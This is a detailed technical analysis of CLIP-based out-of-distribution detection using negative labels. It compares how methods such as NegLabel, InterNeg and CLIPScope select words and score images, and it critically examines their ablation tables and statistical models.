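A word that is far from the class names in CLIP's text space can still match images of those classes, because CLIP's training compares images with texts and never compares two texts directly. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* gives an example in which the rule selected "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, as a negative label, yet an ImageNet photograph of a triceratops matched that word better than it matched its own class name.

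The paper's alternative, InterNeg, measures distance to images. It averages the vectors of 16 training images per class to get a typical image vector pᵢ, then computes each class name's distance from its own typical image, 1 − cos(eᵢ, pᵢ). A candidate word qualifies only if, for every class, it is farther from the typical image than the class name is. InterNeg ranks the qualifying words by how much their distances exceed those of the class names, summed over all classes. Unlike NegMining's percentile, the qualifying condition applies to every class, so it rules out any word that fits a class's typical image as well as the class name does. It does not test words against individual images, which may differ from the average.

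Changing only the selection rule in this way raised average AUROC from 94.21% to 94.56% and lowered FPR95 from 25.40% to 24.12%. The gain is small and requires labeled ID images, which a zero-shot user does not have. The comparison may understate the benefit because InterNeg uses 2,000 words by default, while NegLabel used 10,000 to reach 25.40%. With 2,000 words, NegMining's FPR95 was 30.42%.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection*, raise a more general objection. CLIP's image vectors and text vectors tend to occupy separate regions, a separation known as the modality gap. They ask which vector would represent each class best if one had labeled images, and prove that this ideal vector is a weighted combination of image vectors. It therefore lies in the space S that the image vectors span. A text vector may have a component outside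 that space, which no ideal vector can match. For text vectors r_y and ideal vectors w_y*, all of length 1, they show that

$$\sum_y \lVert r_y - w_y^{*} \rVert^2 \;\ge\; \sum_y 2\left(1 - \lVert \operatorname{Proj}_S(r_y) \rVert\right),$$

where Proj_S(r_y) is the part of the text vector inside S. If that part has length 0.8, the squared distance for the class is at least 0.4. Hu and colleagues conclude that neither better prompts nor better negative labels can remove the gap by themselves.

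The bound is zero when the image vectors span the whole embedding space, because every text vector then lies entirely within S. The base-size CLIP model's vectors have 512 dimensions, so 512 images are enough if their vectors are linearly independent. Text vectors may still be poor stand-ins for images in that case, but the theorem no longer proves it.

The objection is also more about using text vectors to represent images than about the choice of words. NegMining requires only that most words ranked far from the ID names also be far from ID images, even if texts and images occupy different regions. Hu and colleagues keep the 10,000 words that NegMining selected and use their vectors as a starting point. As test images arrive, they adjust the ID vectors with images that NegLabel scores at 0.95 or above, and the negative vectors with images that it scores at 0.05 or below. Average FPR95 falls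 to 12.79%, about half of NegLabel's, and AUROC rises to 97.75%.

This large gain may not come only from closing the modality gap. Hu and colleagues distinguish two mismatches in NegLabel. The negative labels may differ from the true OOD categories, and text vectors may differ from image vectors (the modality gap). Adjusting the vectors with real OOD images can correct both.

The best evidence for NegMining's premise is its advantage over random selection. At 10,000 words, its FPR95 is more than nine points lower, and the two methods differ only in NegMining's use of text distance. Text distance therefore carries information about images, at least on this benchmark, although selecting words by it leads to individual mistakes such as "Amauropelta".

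Text distance also depends on the prompt around each word. Jiang and colleagues use "The nice {label}." instead of the usual "A photo of a {label}.", and this choice has a much larger effect than the choice of percentile.

| Prompt | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| The nice {label}. | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| {label}. | 93.65% | 28.34% |
| A good photo of a {label}. | 92.33% | 32.65% |
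| A photo of a {label}. | 91.34% | 36.78% |
| A dark photo of a {label}. | 86.50% | 54.00% |

One proposed explanation is that neutral prompt words such as "photo" make all the text vectors more alike, so the distances that NegMining relies on become less distinct. The prompt also affects how images match the words during scoring, so the table does not show how much of the difference comes from word selection.

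### Keeping the nearest words as well

In *CLIPScope*, Fu, Patel and colleagues (2024) use the same 5th-percentile distance but keep both the 5,000 farthest and the 5,000 nearest of WordNet's nouns. They argue that OOD images close to the ID classes are the hardest to detect, so a list of only distant words leaves the most important region uncovered. Rozumnyi and colleagues similarly argue that words selected only for their distance are unlikely to include the close sibling class shown in a difficult image.

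The obvious danger is that the nearest words include synonyms of the ID names. Fu and colleagues accept this and reduce the damage with a different score,

$$p = \frac{p_1\,p_2}{p_0}.$$

Here p₁ is the highest softmax probability over the ID names alone, as in MCM. Only p₂ uses the negative labels: it is the ID names' share of the probability when those labels are included, as in NegLabel but without groups. The term p₀ is the proportion of earlier test images that CLIP assigned to the same ID class. Dividing by p₀ lowers the score of images in classes to which CLIP has assigned many images, on the theory that many OOD images also end up in these classes.

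Their comparison of the lists reports the following FPR95.

| Words | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 nearest and 5,000 farthest | 1.29% | 15.56% | 28.45% | 38.37% |
| 5,000 nearest | 1.01% | 15.98% | 30.02% | 39.27% |
| 5,000 farthest | 12.95% | 17.57% | 29.35% | 36.97% |

The nearest words alone do better than the farthest on iNaturalist and SUN, which seems to contradict the idea behind NegMining. But the iNaturalist result for the farthest words is odd, because NegLabel accepted only 1.39% of the same plants with its own 5,000 farthest words. The two lists differ because Fu and colleagues leave out adjectives and use the prompt "a photo of a", and the scores differ too.

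With p₂ alone and both kinds of words, CLIPScope's FPR95 averaged about 43%, no better than MCM's, so its low error rates depend heavily on p₀ and p₁. NegLabel with the same prompt averaged 36.78%. Most of that difference comes from SUN, where FPR95 was 43.51% with p₂ alone and 26.35% with NegLabel. The nearest words are a plausible cause, but CLIPScope's lack of groups and adjectives may also contribute.

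Fu and colleagues also criticize NegLabel for being sensitive to the number of words and the percentile. Jiang and colleagues' ablations support the first criticism but not the second. CLIPScope is less sensitive to both, mainly because it depends less on the words. When all the OOD images arrive before the ID images, the most favorable order for p₀, CLIPScope reaches an average AUROC of 94.49% with no negative labels and 96.05% with the full 10,000.

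Fu and colleagues also tested whether CLIPScope tolerates negative labels that overlap with the ID classes. They added all 1,000 ID names to the negative labels and saw no clear decline. But this addition cannot change how p₂ ranks images. If A is the total exponentiated similarity to the ID names and N the total for the original negative labels, p₂ changes from A/(A + N) to A/(2A + N), and both increase with A/N. Adding synonyms for only some of the classes would be a harder test, because it would lower the scores of only those classes.

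If nearby words improve coverage, they should help most when the OOD classes resemble the ID classes. Fu and colleagues compared CLIPScope with NegLabel on four such tasks built from small subsets of ImageNet. With 100 ID classes and ten OOD classes, CLIPScope's FPR95 was 25.8%, against 40.2% for NegLabel. NegLabel was better on the other three tasks, by 0.3 to 2.2 points.

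## How an image is scored against the negative labels

With ImageNet-1k as the ID list, the detector compares each image with 1,000 ID names and 10,000 negative labels. It then combines these 11,000 similarities into one score that should be high for ID images and low for OOD images. Jiang and colleagues require the score to rise with similarity to the ID names and fall with similarity to the negative labels. Many formulas meet this requirement, but some work far better than others.

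### The NegLabel score

For an image x with similarities s₁ to s_K to the ID names and s̃₁ to s̃_M to the negative labels, the NegLabel score is

$$S(x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{s_i/\tau} + \sum_{j=1}^{M} e^{\tilde s_j/\tau}}.$$

As in Fort and colleagues' method, the score is the total probability that a softmax over the combined list assigns to the ID names. It lies between 0 and 1, and calculating it does not change which class CLIP chooses.

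The negative labels can separate the two photographs that MCM scored equally in the earlier example, the ambiguous dog (similarities of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.10 to the ID names) and the unrelated image (0.20, 0.20 and 0.00). Suppose that both photographs have a similarity of 0.15 to each of 10,000 negative labels. At a temperature of 0.01, the NegLabel score is 0.998 for the dog and 0.029 for the unrelated photograph. The dog scores high because two ID names fit it much better than any negative label does. Those names fit the unrelated photograph only slightly better than each negative label does, so the 10,000 weak matches together outweigh them.

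### Sum, exponential and ratio

Jiang and colleagues compared several scoring formulas on the standard ImageNet-1k test, using 10,000 mined words and omitting the separate grouping step.

| Score | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the ID exponentials, divided by the sum for all labels (NegLabel) | 93.76% | 28.19% |
| Largest ID exponential, divided by the sum for all labels | 93.46% | 27.48% |
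| Largest ID cosine, divided by the sum of all cosines | 92.98% | 30.87% |
| Sum of the ID cosines, divided by the sum of all cosines | 80.21% | 68.26% |
| Sum of the ID cosines, minus a tenth of the sum for the negative labels | 81.27% | 65.51% |

NegLabel sums the exponentials for all the ID names because an image may fit several of them. If the numerator contained only the largest exponential, the ambiguous dog would score 0.499 instead of 0.998, although either breed would make it an ID image. Jiang and colleagues show an ImageNet image of a husky wearing a shark costume. CLIP classifies it as a great white shark and also does not clearly separate husky from malamute, but all three are ID classes.

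The measured results only partly support this argument. The sum raises AUROC by 0.30 points over the maximum, but it also raises FPR95, where lower is better, by 0.71 points. Jiang and colleagues call the sum better, which is true only of AUROC. The FPR95 comparison varies by dataset, with the sum lower on iNaturalist and SUN and the maximum lower on Places and Textures.

They also credit the sum with making the method robust to unusual ID images. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies, MCM's average FPR95 rises from 43.93% to 80.88%, while NegLabel's rises from 25.40% to 43.23%. MCM needs one class to score well above the others, so it performs worse when CLIP confuses the classes. But NegLabel also uses negative labels, which MCM does not, so the experiment does not show how much of the difference comes from the sum.

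The exponential has a much larger effect than the choice between sum and maximum. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.15 to all 11,000 labels. Without the exponential, the ID names contribute 150 of the total of 1,650, or 9.091%. If the similarity to one ID name rises to 0.30, a clear match, their share rises only to 9.099%, because the thousands of irrelevant labels still make up nearly all of the total. With the exponential at a temperature of 0.01, the matching label contributes about 3.3 million times as much as each of the others.

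Taking the maximum also isolates the best match, which explains why the score based on the largest raw cosine does nearly as well as the exponential scores. Its denominator is roughly the image's average similarity to all labels, so the score measures how far the image's similarity to the best ID name exceeds that average. MCM at temperature 1 makes the same comparison, but only against the average for ID names.

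A ratio of exponentials has an advantage over a difference because, as with MCM, adding the same amount to every similarity leaves the ratio unchanged. At a temperature of 0.01, raising every similarity by 0.02 would make the difference 7.4 times as large, even though the image matched the ID names no better relative to the negative labels.

The tests by Jiang and colleagues give mixed support for their conclusion that ratios outperform differences. With raw cosines, the difference is slightly better than the ratio. The ratio is clearly better only when the score counts the labels above a fixed similarity (90.07% AUROC against 85.33%). They did not test a difference of exponentials, which would be the closest comparison to NegLabel.

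The method also depends on cosine similarity. Replacing it with L1 distance or KL divergence lowered average AUROC to 78.37% and 79.85%, respectively. CLIP's training optimizes cosine similarity, so a large drop is unsurprising.

### One collision among 10,000 words

The exponential makes the score sensitive to a single negative label. At a temperature of 0.01, a label with a similarity 0.03 higher than another's counts about 20 times as much.

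Take a photograph of a husky in front of a sled, where "sled" is a negative label. The photograph has a similarity of 0.30 to "husky", 0.27 to "sled" and 0.15 to each of the other 9,999 negative labels. Ignoring the other ID names and dividing every term by the exponential for "husky", the score is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-3} + 9{,}999\,e^{-15}} = \frac{1}{1 + 0.0498 + 0.0031} \approx 0.950.$$

If the sled is more prominent and its similarity rises to 0.33, the second term in the denominator becomes e³, or about 20.1. The score falls to 0.047, although the photograph fits "husky" as well as before and still does not resemble the other 9,999 words.

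Collisions of this size occur in practice. In an example from *NegRefine*, an ImageNet photograph of a daisy has a similarity of 0.319 to "daisy" and 0.348 to the negative label "blue-eyed african daisy". The gap of 0.029 is almost the same as in the invented case.

Jiang and colleagues describe a trade-off: a longer list of negative labels covers more OOD images, but it is also more likely to include a word that accidentally matches an ID image.

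### Splitting the words into groups

Their remedy is to divide the negative labels into groups of equal size, compute a separate score for each group and average the scores. Every group uses the full list of ID names. If A is the sum of exponentials for the ID names and N_b is the sum for the negative labels in group b, the score with B groups is

$$S_{\text{group}}(x) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{A}{A + N_b}.$$

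The default is 100 groups of 100 words. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* keeps the default number of groups and describes the division as random. It interprets the average as an estimate of an image's expected score against a small random sample of negative labels.

In the sled example, the collision now affects only one group. That group scores 0.047 and the other 99 score almost exactly 1, so the average is 0.990. A collision in one group can lower the average by at most 0.01, however strong it is.

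The following table compares the two ways of scoring for six invented images.

| Image | Similarity to best ID name | Similarity to negative labels | One group | 100 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky, sled in the background | 0.30 | one at 0.27, the rest at 0.15 | 0.950 | above 0.999 |
| Husky, prominent sled | 0.30 | one at 0.33, the rest at 0.15 | 0.047 | 0.990 |
| Husky, blurred | 0.24 | all at 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.869 |
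| Machine part (OOD) | 0.22 | all at 0.15 | 0.099 | 0.916 |
| Cactus (OOD) | 0.22 | one at 0.30, the rest at 0.15 | 0.0003 | 0.907 |
| Forest (OOD) | 0.22 | 1,000 at 0.22, ten in each group; the rest at 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.090 |

Grouping raises every score, but the user would also set a higher threshold, so detection improves only if the order of the images changes. With a single group, the husky with the prominent sled scores below the machine part, so any threshold that accepts the husky also accepts the machine part. With 100 groups, the husky scores higher than the machine part.

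Grouping can also make an OOD image harder to reject, as the cactus shows. The cactus matches a negative label very well and no ID name, so its score is close to zero with a single group. With several groups, that match lowers the score of only one group, and the average rises to 0.907, almost the same as for the machine part, which matches nothing. The cactus now scores above the blurred husky, so a threshold low enough to accept the husky would also accept the cactus.

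The forest still gets a low score because it is moderately similar to words in every group. Grouping therefore works well only if OOD images tend to resemble many negative labels. Jiang and colleagues' example images partly support this. CLIP often spreads an OOD image's probability over several negative labels because it is poor at telling similar things apart. But if an image strongly matches five words in five different groups, its score drops by only about 0.05, so an image must resemble far more than a handful of words to get a low score.

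Grouping can change the ranking of images only when an image's total for the negative labels, N, is spread unevenly across the B groups. If N is spread evenly, every group scores A/(A + N/B), which ranks images in the same order as the ungrouped score, A/(A + N), because both increase with A/N. If the spread is uneven, the average group score is higher than it would be for an even spread, because A/(A + N_b) is a convex function of N_b, the total for group b. Grouping therefore favors images whose resemblance to the negative labels is concentrated in a few groups. This helps when the concentration comes from a sled beside a husky, but hurts when it comes from the one negative label that correctly describes a cactus.

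*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* distinguishes two kinds of error on ID images. In the first, the best negative label beats the best ID name. In the second, no single negative label beats the best ID name, but the negative labels' combined total exceeds that of the ID names. Grouping addresses mainly the first kind. The blurred husky is an example of the second, and because its weak matches are spread evenly, grouping does not improve its score relative to the machine part's.

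### How much grouping helps

On the standard test, grouping lowers NegLabel's average FPR95 from 28.19% to 25.40%. The exact number of groups hardly matters.

| Groups | Words per group | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 93.76% | 28.19% |
| 50 | 200 | 94.19% | 25.51% |
| 100 | 100 | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| 200 | 50 | 94.22% | 25.43% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 94.16% | 25.82% |

FPR95 improves most on Places, where it falls from 40.35% to 35.59%. This fits the analysis above, since a photograph of a whole scene is likely to resemble many words.

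Grouping can also compensate for a shorter list. When Jiang and colleagues used only 20 of the 100 groups, or 2,000 words, average FPR95 was 26.30%, lower than the 28.19% for all 10,000 words in a single group. Even ten groups, or 1,000 words, gave 27.48%.

With 10,000 words drawn at random from WordNet, grouping lowered FPR95 only from 34.82% to 34.69%. This is harder to reconcile with the explanation that grouping protects ID images against collisions, since grouping should then help most when the list contains many words close to the ID names. One possible reason is that a random list contains so many close words that an ID image collides with some in a large share of the groups. Averaging can dilute the effect of one bad group in 100, but not of 50. Counting the affected groups for each image would test this, but Jiang and colleagues do not report such a count.

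Adaloglou and colleagues found that grouping lowered AUROC in tests with the much larger ViT-H model and 40,000 negative labels, and they left it out of their experiments. The cause is uncertain because their setup differs from the original in its model, list length, prompts, temperature and OOD images. One possible explanation is that a stronger model matches an OOD object to a few correct words, as in the cactus example, instead of spreading its similarity over many wrong ones, so grouping discards useful evidence.

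It is therefore best to treat grouping as optional. A user with a different model or list should compare the grouped and ungrouped scores on labeled examples, if any are available. The user also has to set the threshold again whenever the number of groups changes, because a score of 0.9 means something quite different with one group than with 100.

### The temperature

Jiang and colleagues tested 41 temperatures between 0.001 and 10, with 100 groups. They report that performance rises with the temperature, peaks at 0.01 and then declines, but the published numbers vary less regularly than that.

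| Temperature | Average AUROC | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0010 | 93.10% | 26.86% |
| 0.0063 | 94.18% | 25.24% |
| 0.0100 | 94.21% | 25.40% |
| 0.0158 | 94.02% | 27.59% |
| 0.0251 | 84.83% | 58.93% |
| 0.0316 | 93.09% | 27.05% |
| 0.2512 | 94.11% | 25.20% |
| 0.3162 | 94.22% | 25.50% |
| 1.0000 | 87.78% | 52.85% |
| 10.0000 | 81.32% | 65.12% |

At the lowest temperatures in the table, only the best ID name and the best negative label affect each group's score, so that score is close to 0 or 1. The final score is then roughly the share of groups in which the best ID name matches the image better than the best negative label does, and even this crude measure gives an FPR95 below 27%. From 0.0032 to 0.01, FPR95 varies by less than 0.4 points, so the default does not need fine adjustment. Above 0.0158, performance gets much worse because the many weak matches begin to outweigh the strong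 ones.

At 0.0316, performance suddenly recovers to almost exactly its level at 0.001. It then rises to a second peak near 0.32 and declines again. Some of the later rows nearly duplicate earlier ones. The averages for 0.1585 and 0.0025 are identical, at 93.75% AUROC and 26.08% FPR95, and those for 1.5849 and 0.0251 differ by only 0.01 and 0.02 points.

The formula does not explain the second peak. At a temperature of 0.3162, a clear match at 0.30 counts only 1.6 times as much as a mismatch at 0.15. A single match among 11,000 labels should then have almost no influence, and performance should be close to the 80.21% AUROC of the raw cosine ratio. The most likely explanation is that the later rows list the wrong temperatures. Jiang and colleagues do not comment on the second peak. For anyone applying the formula as written, 0.32 is not a safe alternative to 0.01.

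Later papers do not always state temperatures on the same scale. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* gives the same formula but lists a temperature of 1.0. This would equal 0.01 if the code first multiplies the cosines by 100, the largest factor that CLIP's training allows. The same conversion cannot explain Jiang and colleagues' second peak, which is near 0.32, because it would put that peak at 1. Adaloglou and colleagues use a tenth of each model's pretraining temperature.

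### Computing cost

Because the list of negative labels is fixed, the detector needs only each image's cosine similarities to the stored label vectors. With 10,000 labels and vectors of 512 numbers, this takes about ten million arithmetic operations per image. The vectors occupy about 20 megabytes at 32-bit precision. Grouping the labels requires no further comparisons, because it only changes how the detector adds up the similarities.

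Jiang and colleagues report that detection takes about 1 millisecond per image on one graphics card, and that the negative labels usually add less than 1% to the time CLIP needs to process an image. The two figures are compatible if the 1 millisecond includes encoding the image.

Methods that do more work for each test image are slower. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* measured an average of 6.7 milliseconds per image for the full version of InterNeg, which turns confidently rejected images into additional negative vectors. AdaNeg, an earlier method that also adapts its negative vectors to the test images, took 5.8 milliseconds. These times come from a slightly different graphics card than NegLabel's, so the comparison with NegLabel is approximate. *NegRefine* has to run the text encoder during testing, because its correction for images that match both kinds of label combines those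 labels into 25 new captions per image.

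## Why added words separate known from unknown images

On the standard ImageNet-1k test, NegLabel accepts 25.40% of OOD images, compared with 43.93% for MCM. Jiang and colleagues explain the improvement statistically. Each negative label is a weak yes-or-no test of whether an image is OOD, and thousands of them together make a strong test, much as many coin tosses reveal a slight bias.

### The counting argument

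The argument has four premises.

1. A negative label either matches an image or does not. An image "activates" the label when their similarity exceeds a fixed threshold.
2. An ID image activates each negative label with probability p₁, and an OOD image does so with probability p₂.
3. p₂ is larger than p₁.
4. Activations are independent, so whether an image activates one label has no bearing on whether it activates another.

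This argument uses a simpler detector than NegLabel, one that counts the negative labels an image activates and rejects images with high counts. If an ID image activates each negative label with probability p₁ and an OOD image does so with probability p₂, then their average counts over M labels are Mp₁ and Mp₂. The gap between these averages grows in proportion to M, but the random spread around each average grows only with the square root of M. The counts for ID and OOD images therefore overlap less as the list gets longer.

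For large M the counts are approximately normal, and the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts a share λ of ID images is

$$\text{FPR}_\lambda = \Phi\!\left(\frac{z_\lambda\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)} - \sqrt{M}\,(p_2-p_1)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)}}\right).$$

Here Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and z_λ is the point below which a share λ of that distribution lies. For FPR95, z_λ is 1.645. (Jiang and colleagues write the same formula with the error function.)

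Suppose p₁ is 0.01, p₂ is 0.02 and M is 1,000. ID images have an average count of 10 with a standard deviation of 3.15, so a detector that accepts 95% of them needs a cut-off of about 15.2. OOD images have an average count of 20 with a standard deviation of 4.43. The cut-off is 1.09 standard deviations below that average, so the detector wrongly accepts 13.8% of OOD images. The table repeats the calculation for longer lists and adds NegLabel's measured results.

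| Negative labels | Average count, ID | Average count, OOD | FPR95 in the model | FPR95 measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 13.8% | 36.14% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 2.1% | 30.42% |
| 5,000 | 50 | 100 | 0.005% | 26.63% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | below 0.000001% | 25.40% |

The formula also supports using NegMining. A larger gap between p₂ and p₁ lowers the error, so words that ID images seldom match are more useful.

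### Which premise fails

The rates in the example are invented, but no other rates would fit the measurements either. For any p₁ and p₂ that give 36.14% at 1,000 labels, the formula gives at most about 13% at 10,000, because the term with √M becomes 3.16 times as large. The measured value at 10,000 is nearly twice that.

Jiang and colleagues write that the improvement has a limit because, as the list grows, new labels either distinguish less well between ID and OOD images or overlap in meaning with existing ones. In the first case p₂ − p₁ shrinks, and in the second the activations are no longer independent. They also show that the conclusion holds when each label has its own probability, because the count is still approximately normal as long as the labels remain independent.

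Their experiment with randomly chosen words helps to tell the two problems apart. Random words have the same average p₁ and p₂ however many of them the detector uses, so the gap does not shrink. Given the measured 35.69% at 1,000 random words, the formula predicts at most 0.5% at 50,000, but the measured value is 34.03%. A shrinking gap cannot explain this plateau, so the most likely cause is that the independence assumption fails. The evidence is indirect because these runs used the NegLabel score rather than a simple count.

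Very little dependence is enough to cause a plateau. If every pair of labels has a correlation of ρ, then M labels are worth only

$$\frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones, and this number never exceeds 1/ρ. With the rates from the example and a correlation of just 0.0014, 10,000 labels are worth about 670 independent ones. The formula then gives an FPR95 of 39% at 1,000 labels and 25% at 10,000, close to what Jiang and colleagues measured. Other combinations of rates and correlation would fit too, so this is not an estimate of the true correlation.

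Labels can be dependent because they mean the same thing. Chen and colleagues give the example of "smartphone", "mobile phone" and "cellphone", which an image will activate together or not at all. Labels can also be dependent because some images activate more labels than others. A photograph of a crowded kitchen probably activates more labels than one of a bird against the sky, even if both show ID classes. The model does not account for this difference because it gives every ID image the same p₁.

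Such differences can make FPR95 very high even when AUROC is high. Suppose 90% of ID images activate 1% of the labels, the other 10% activate 3%, and all OOD images activate 2%. With 10,000 labels, the three groups have average counts of 100, 300 and 200 and hardly overlap. To accept 95% of ID images, the detector must accept half of those with counts near 300, so it also accepts nearly every OOD image. FPR95 is therefore close to 100%, although AUROC is about 90%. Adding labels makes the counts more precise but doesn't change the order of the groups.

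OOD images also vary in how well the mined words match them. *OT-DETECTOR*, a 2025 method that compares whole batches of test images with the ID names, plots NegLabel's scores for the Places images. Many of them score high, which *OT-DETECTOR* attributes to OOD images that resemble ID classes and that the mined words fail to match. For such images p₂ may be no larger than p₁, which would violate the third premise. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested this case with outliers that are mostly close relatives of ImageNet classes. Far WordNet words lowered mean FPR95 by only 3.2 points compared with the best detector that used no negative labels.

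### Why performance peaks

As the list of mined words grows, the measured error falls and then rises. The counting formula cannot reproduce this pattern with fixed rates. Chen and colleagues keep the counting detector but let p₁ rise as NegMining adds words closer to the ID names.

Let N be the number of words in the pool and r the fraction the detector uses, so that M = rN. In the model, p₁ starts at a low value p₀ and rises, reaching p₂ when the detector uses every word. The model holds p₂ constant, on the grounds that a word's distance from the ID names does not affect whether it fits an OOD image.

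To get a definite answer they add two simplifications. They assume that p₁ rises in a straight line, and they set the detector to accept only 50% of ID images, which makes z_λ zero. The formula becomes

$$\text{FPR}_{50} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\sqrt{N}\,(p_2-p_0)}{\sqrt{p_2(1-p_2)-v}}\;\sqrt{r}\,(1-r)\right),$$

where v is the variance of the OOD activation probabilities across labels. Only the factor √r(1 − r) depends on how much of the pool the detector uses. The √r represents the benefit of averaging over more words, and the 1 − r represents the shrinking gap between the rates. Their product is largest at r = 1/3. The table compares it with Chen and colleagues' measurements of NegLabel.

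| Share of the pool used | √r(1 − r), higher is better | NegLabel FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.139 | 32.89% |
| 5% | 0.212 | 27.98% |
| 10% | 0.285 | 25.99% |
| 15% | 0.329 | 25.55% |
| 20% | 0.358 | 25.74% |
| 30% | 0.383 | 27.01% |
| 50% | 0.354 | 29.09% |
| 80% | 0.179 | 32.25% |
| 100% | 0 | 33.91% |

The model predicts the general shape correctly, but its peak is at 33% of the pool, while the best measured value is at 15%. One possible reason is the assumption that p₁ rises linearly with r. If p₁ rose with the square root of r, the peak would be at 25%, and if it rose with the square of r, at 45%.

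The position of the peak also depends on the 50% threshold. Chen and colleagues argue that the error at other thresholds should follow a similar trend because it changes smoothly with the threshold, but the peak can still move. At the usual 95%, the term with z_λ returns and grows with p₁, which penalizes long lists. If the average OOD image activates 100 words in the whole pool and p₀ is close to zero, the peak moves from 33% to about 28%. Dependence between labels would lower it further, because extra words would then add less.

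A constant p₂ is doubtful too. Detection works best with a shorter list for the iNaturalist plants than for the other collections, which would be harder to explain if a word's distance from the ID names didn't affect how well it matches OOD images.

The model differs most from the measurements at the end of the table, where the detector uses the whole pool. Under the model, ID and OOD images then activate equally many labels, so detection should be no better than chance, with an FPR50 of 50%. In Chen and colleagues' plot, the measured FPR50 is below 3% at every list size. NegLabel with the whole pool also has a much lower FPR95 than MCM.

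The model is more useful as a guide to choosing a pool. At the peak, error falls as the pool grows and as OOD images activate more of its words. When the probabilities are small and p₀ is close to zero, both effects are nearly captured by Np₂, the average number of pool words that an OOD image activates. Adding words that match no image increases N but lowers p₂ by the same factor, so it doesn't reduce error. Adding synonyms increases Np₂, but their activations depend on those of the words already in the pool. Chen and colleagues conclude that a pool needs additional words that OOD images activate often and independently, which led them to make up their own labels.

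### What counting leaves out

Both models count activated negative labels and do not use the ID names. Jiang and colleagues tested this counting score with 10,000 mined words, treating a label as activated when its similarity to the image was at least 0.25. The table compares its AUROC with that of two other scores that do not use groups.

| OOD set | Count of negative labels only | Highest similarity to an ID name only | NegLabel score |
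|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 98.97% | 87.75% | 99.30% |
| SUN | 75.98% | 89.10% | 95.06% |
| Places | 62.04% | 88.35% | 90.90% |
| Textures | 75.47% | 82.30% | 89.76% |
| Average | 78.12% | 86.87% | 93.76% |

The AUROC of 78.12% shows that negative labels carry information by themselves, since chance is 50%. Jiang and colleagues take it as support for their theory, but 10,000 independent tests should give a much higher AUROC. With p₁ at 1%, the counting model gives an AUROC of 78% only if p₂ is about 1.11%, and it gives practically 100% if p₂ is 2%.

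Counting the matching words is almost enough to separate the plant images from ID images, but it is not much better than chance for Places. A photograph of a street or a living room contains many things, and so do many ID photographs, so their counts are often similar. An ID photograph usually also matches its own class name well. The NegLabel score uses this by comparing how well an image matches the ID names with how well it matches the negative labels, and on Places its AUROC is almost 29 points higher than the count's.

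This comparison also explains how NegLabel can work with the whole lexicon. Even if ID and OOD images match the same number of words, ID images can still match the class names better. The negative labels then serve mainly as a reference level for how strongly an image resembles words in general.

*Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* develops a theory closer to this view. It treats the negative labels as a random sample from a larger population of words. As the sample grows, the score converges to

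$$\frac{A}{A + c\,\bar{E}},$$

where A is the sum of the exponentials for the ID names, c is a constant, and Ē is the image's average exponential over the whole population. More words make the estimate of Ē more accurate, but the limit is a fixed score with its own error rate. Performance should therefore level off, as it does with random words, and not approach perfection.

The paper also bounds the expected error of its estimate, and the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of words. However, the bound is too loose to be of much practical use because it contains the exponential of three times the factor that multiplies the cosine similarities. At the usual temperature of 0.01, this factor is 100, and the bound exceeds 10⁶³ even with 12,000 words.

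According to this theory, the remaining problem is bias, because some sampled words describe ID classes. The proposed method picks words from dense regions of the lexicon rather than words far from the ID names. It then subtracts an estimate of what the ID-like words contribute to the average. Its average FPR95 is 22.37% and its AUROC 94.52%, slightly better than NegLabel on both measures, so choosing the farthest words is not the only way to get a low error.

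### How much of the gain comes from the prompt

Part of NegLabel's advantage over MCM may come from its prompt, which is "The nice {label}." rather than the usual "A photo of a {label}." The next table breaks down the improvement by OOD collection, using Jiang and colleagues' results for MCM and for lists of 10,000 words. Values are FPR95 except in the last row.

| OOD set | MCM | Random words, "The nice" | Mined words, "A photo of a" | Mined words, label alone | Mined words, "The nice" |
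|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 32.20% | 9.11% | 1.74% | 1.91% | 1.91% |
| SUN | 38.80% | 28.67% | 26.35% | 19.32% | 20.53% |
| Places | 46.20% | 45.10% | 46.92% | 32.79% | 35.59% |
| Textures | 58.50% | 55.87% | 72.11% | 59.34% | 43.56% |
| Average | 43.93% | 34.69% | 36.78% | 28.34% | 25.40% |
| Average AUROC | 90.82% | 92.01% | 91.34% | 93.65% | 94.21% |

Random words provide about half of the gain in average FPR95, but more than 60% of that improvement comes from the plant images and little from Places and Textures. Mining helps on all four collections and accounts for about two thirds of the total gain in AUROC.

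This split attributes the prompt's contribution to the words. With the usual prompt, mined words improve on MCM by only 7.2 points of FPR95 and half a point of AUROC, and they do worse than random words used with the prompt "The nice". On Textures, their FPR95 is almost 14 points higher than MCM's, so the negative labels seem to hurt detection there. Changing the prompt then lowers average FPR95 by another 11.4 points, about 60% of NegLabel's total advantage over MCM.

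The prompt also affects how negative labels are selected and scored, so one cannot conclude that 60% of the advantage is unrelated to them. Testing MCM with "The nice" would separate these effects, but Jiang and colleagues do not report that result.

The closest evidence comes from *OT-DETECTOR*, which uses ID names but no negative labels. Changing its prompt from "A photo of a" to "The nice" lowered average FPR95 from 23.65% to 21.48%, with most of the improvement on Textures. If MCM improved by the same 2.2 points, its FPR95 would be 41.8%, or 39.9% if it improved by the same proportion. Negative labels would then lower FPR95 by 14 to 16 points with "The nice", compared with 7 points with the usual prompt, so most of the prompt's benefit would come from making the negative labels work better.

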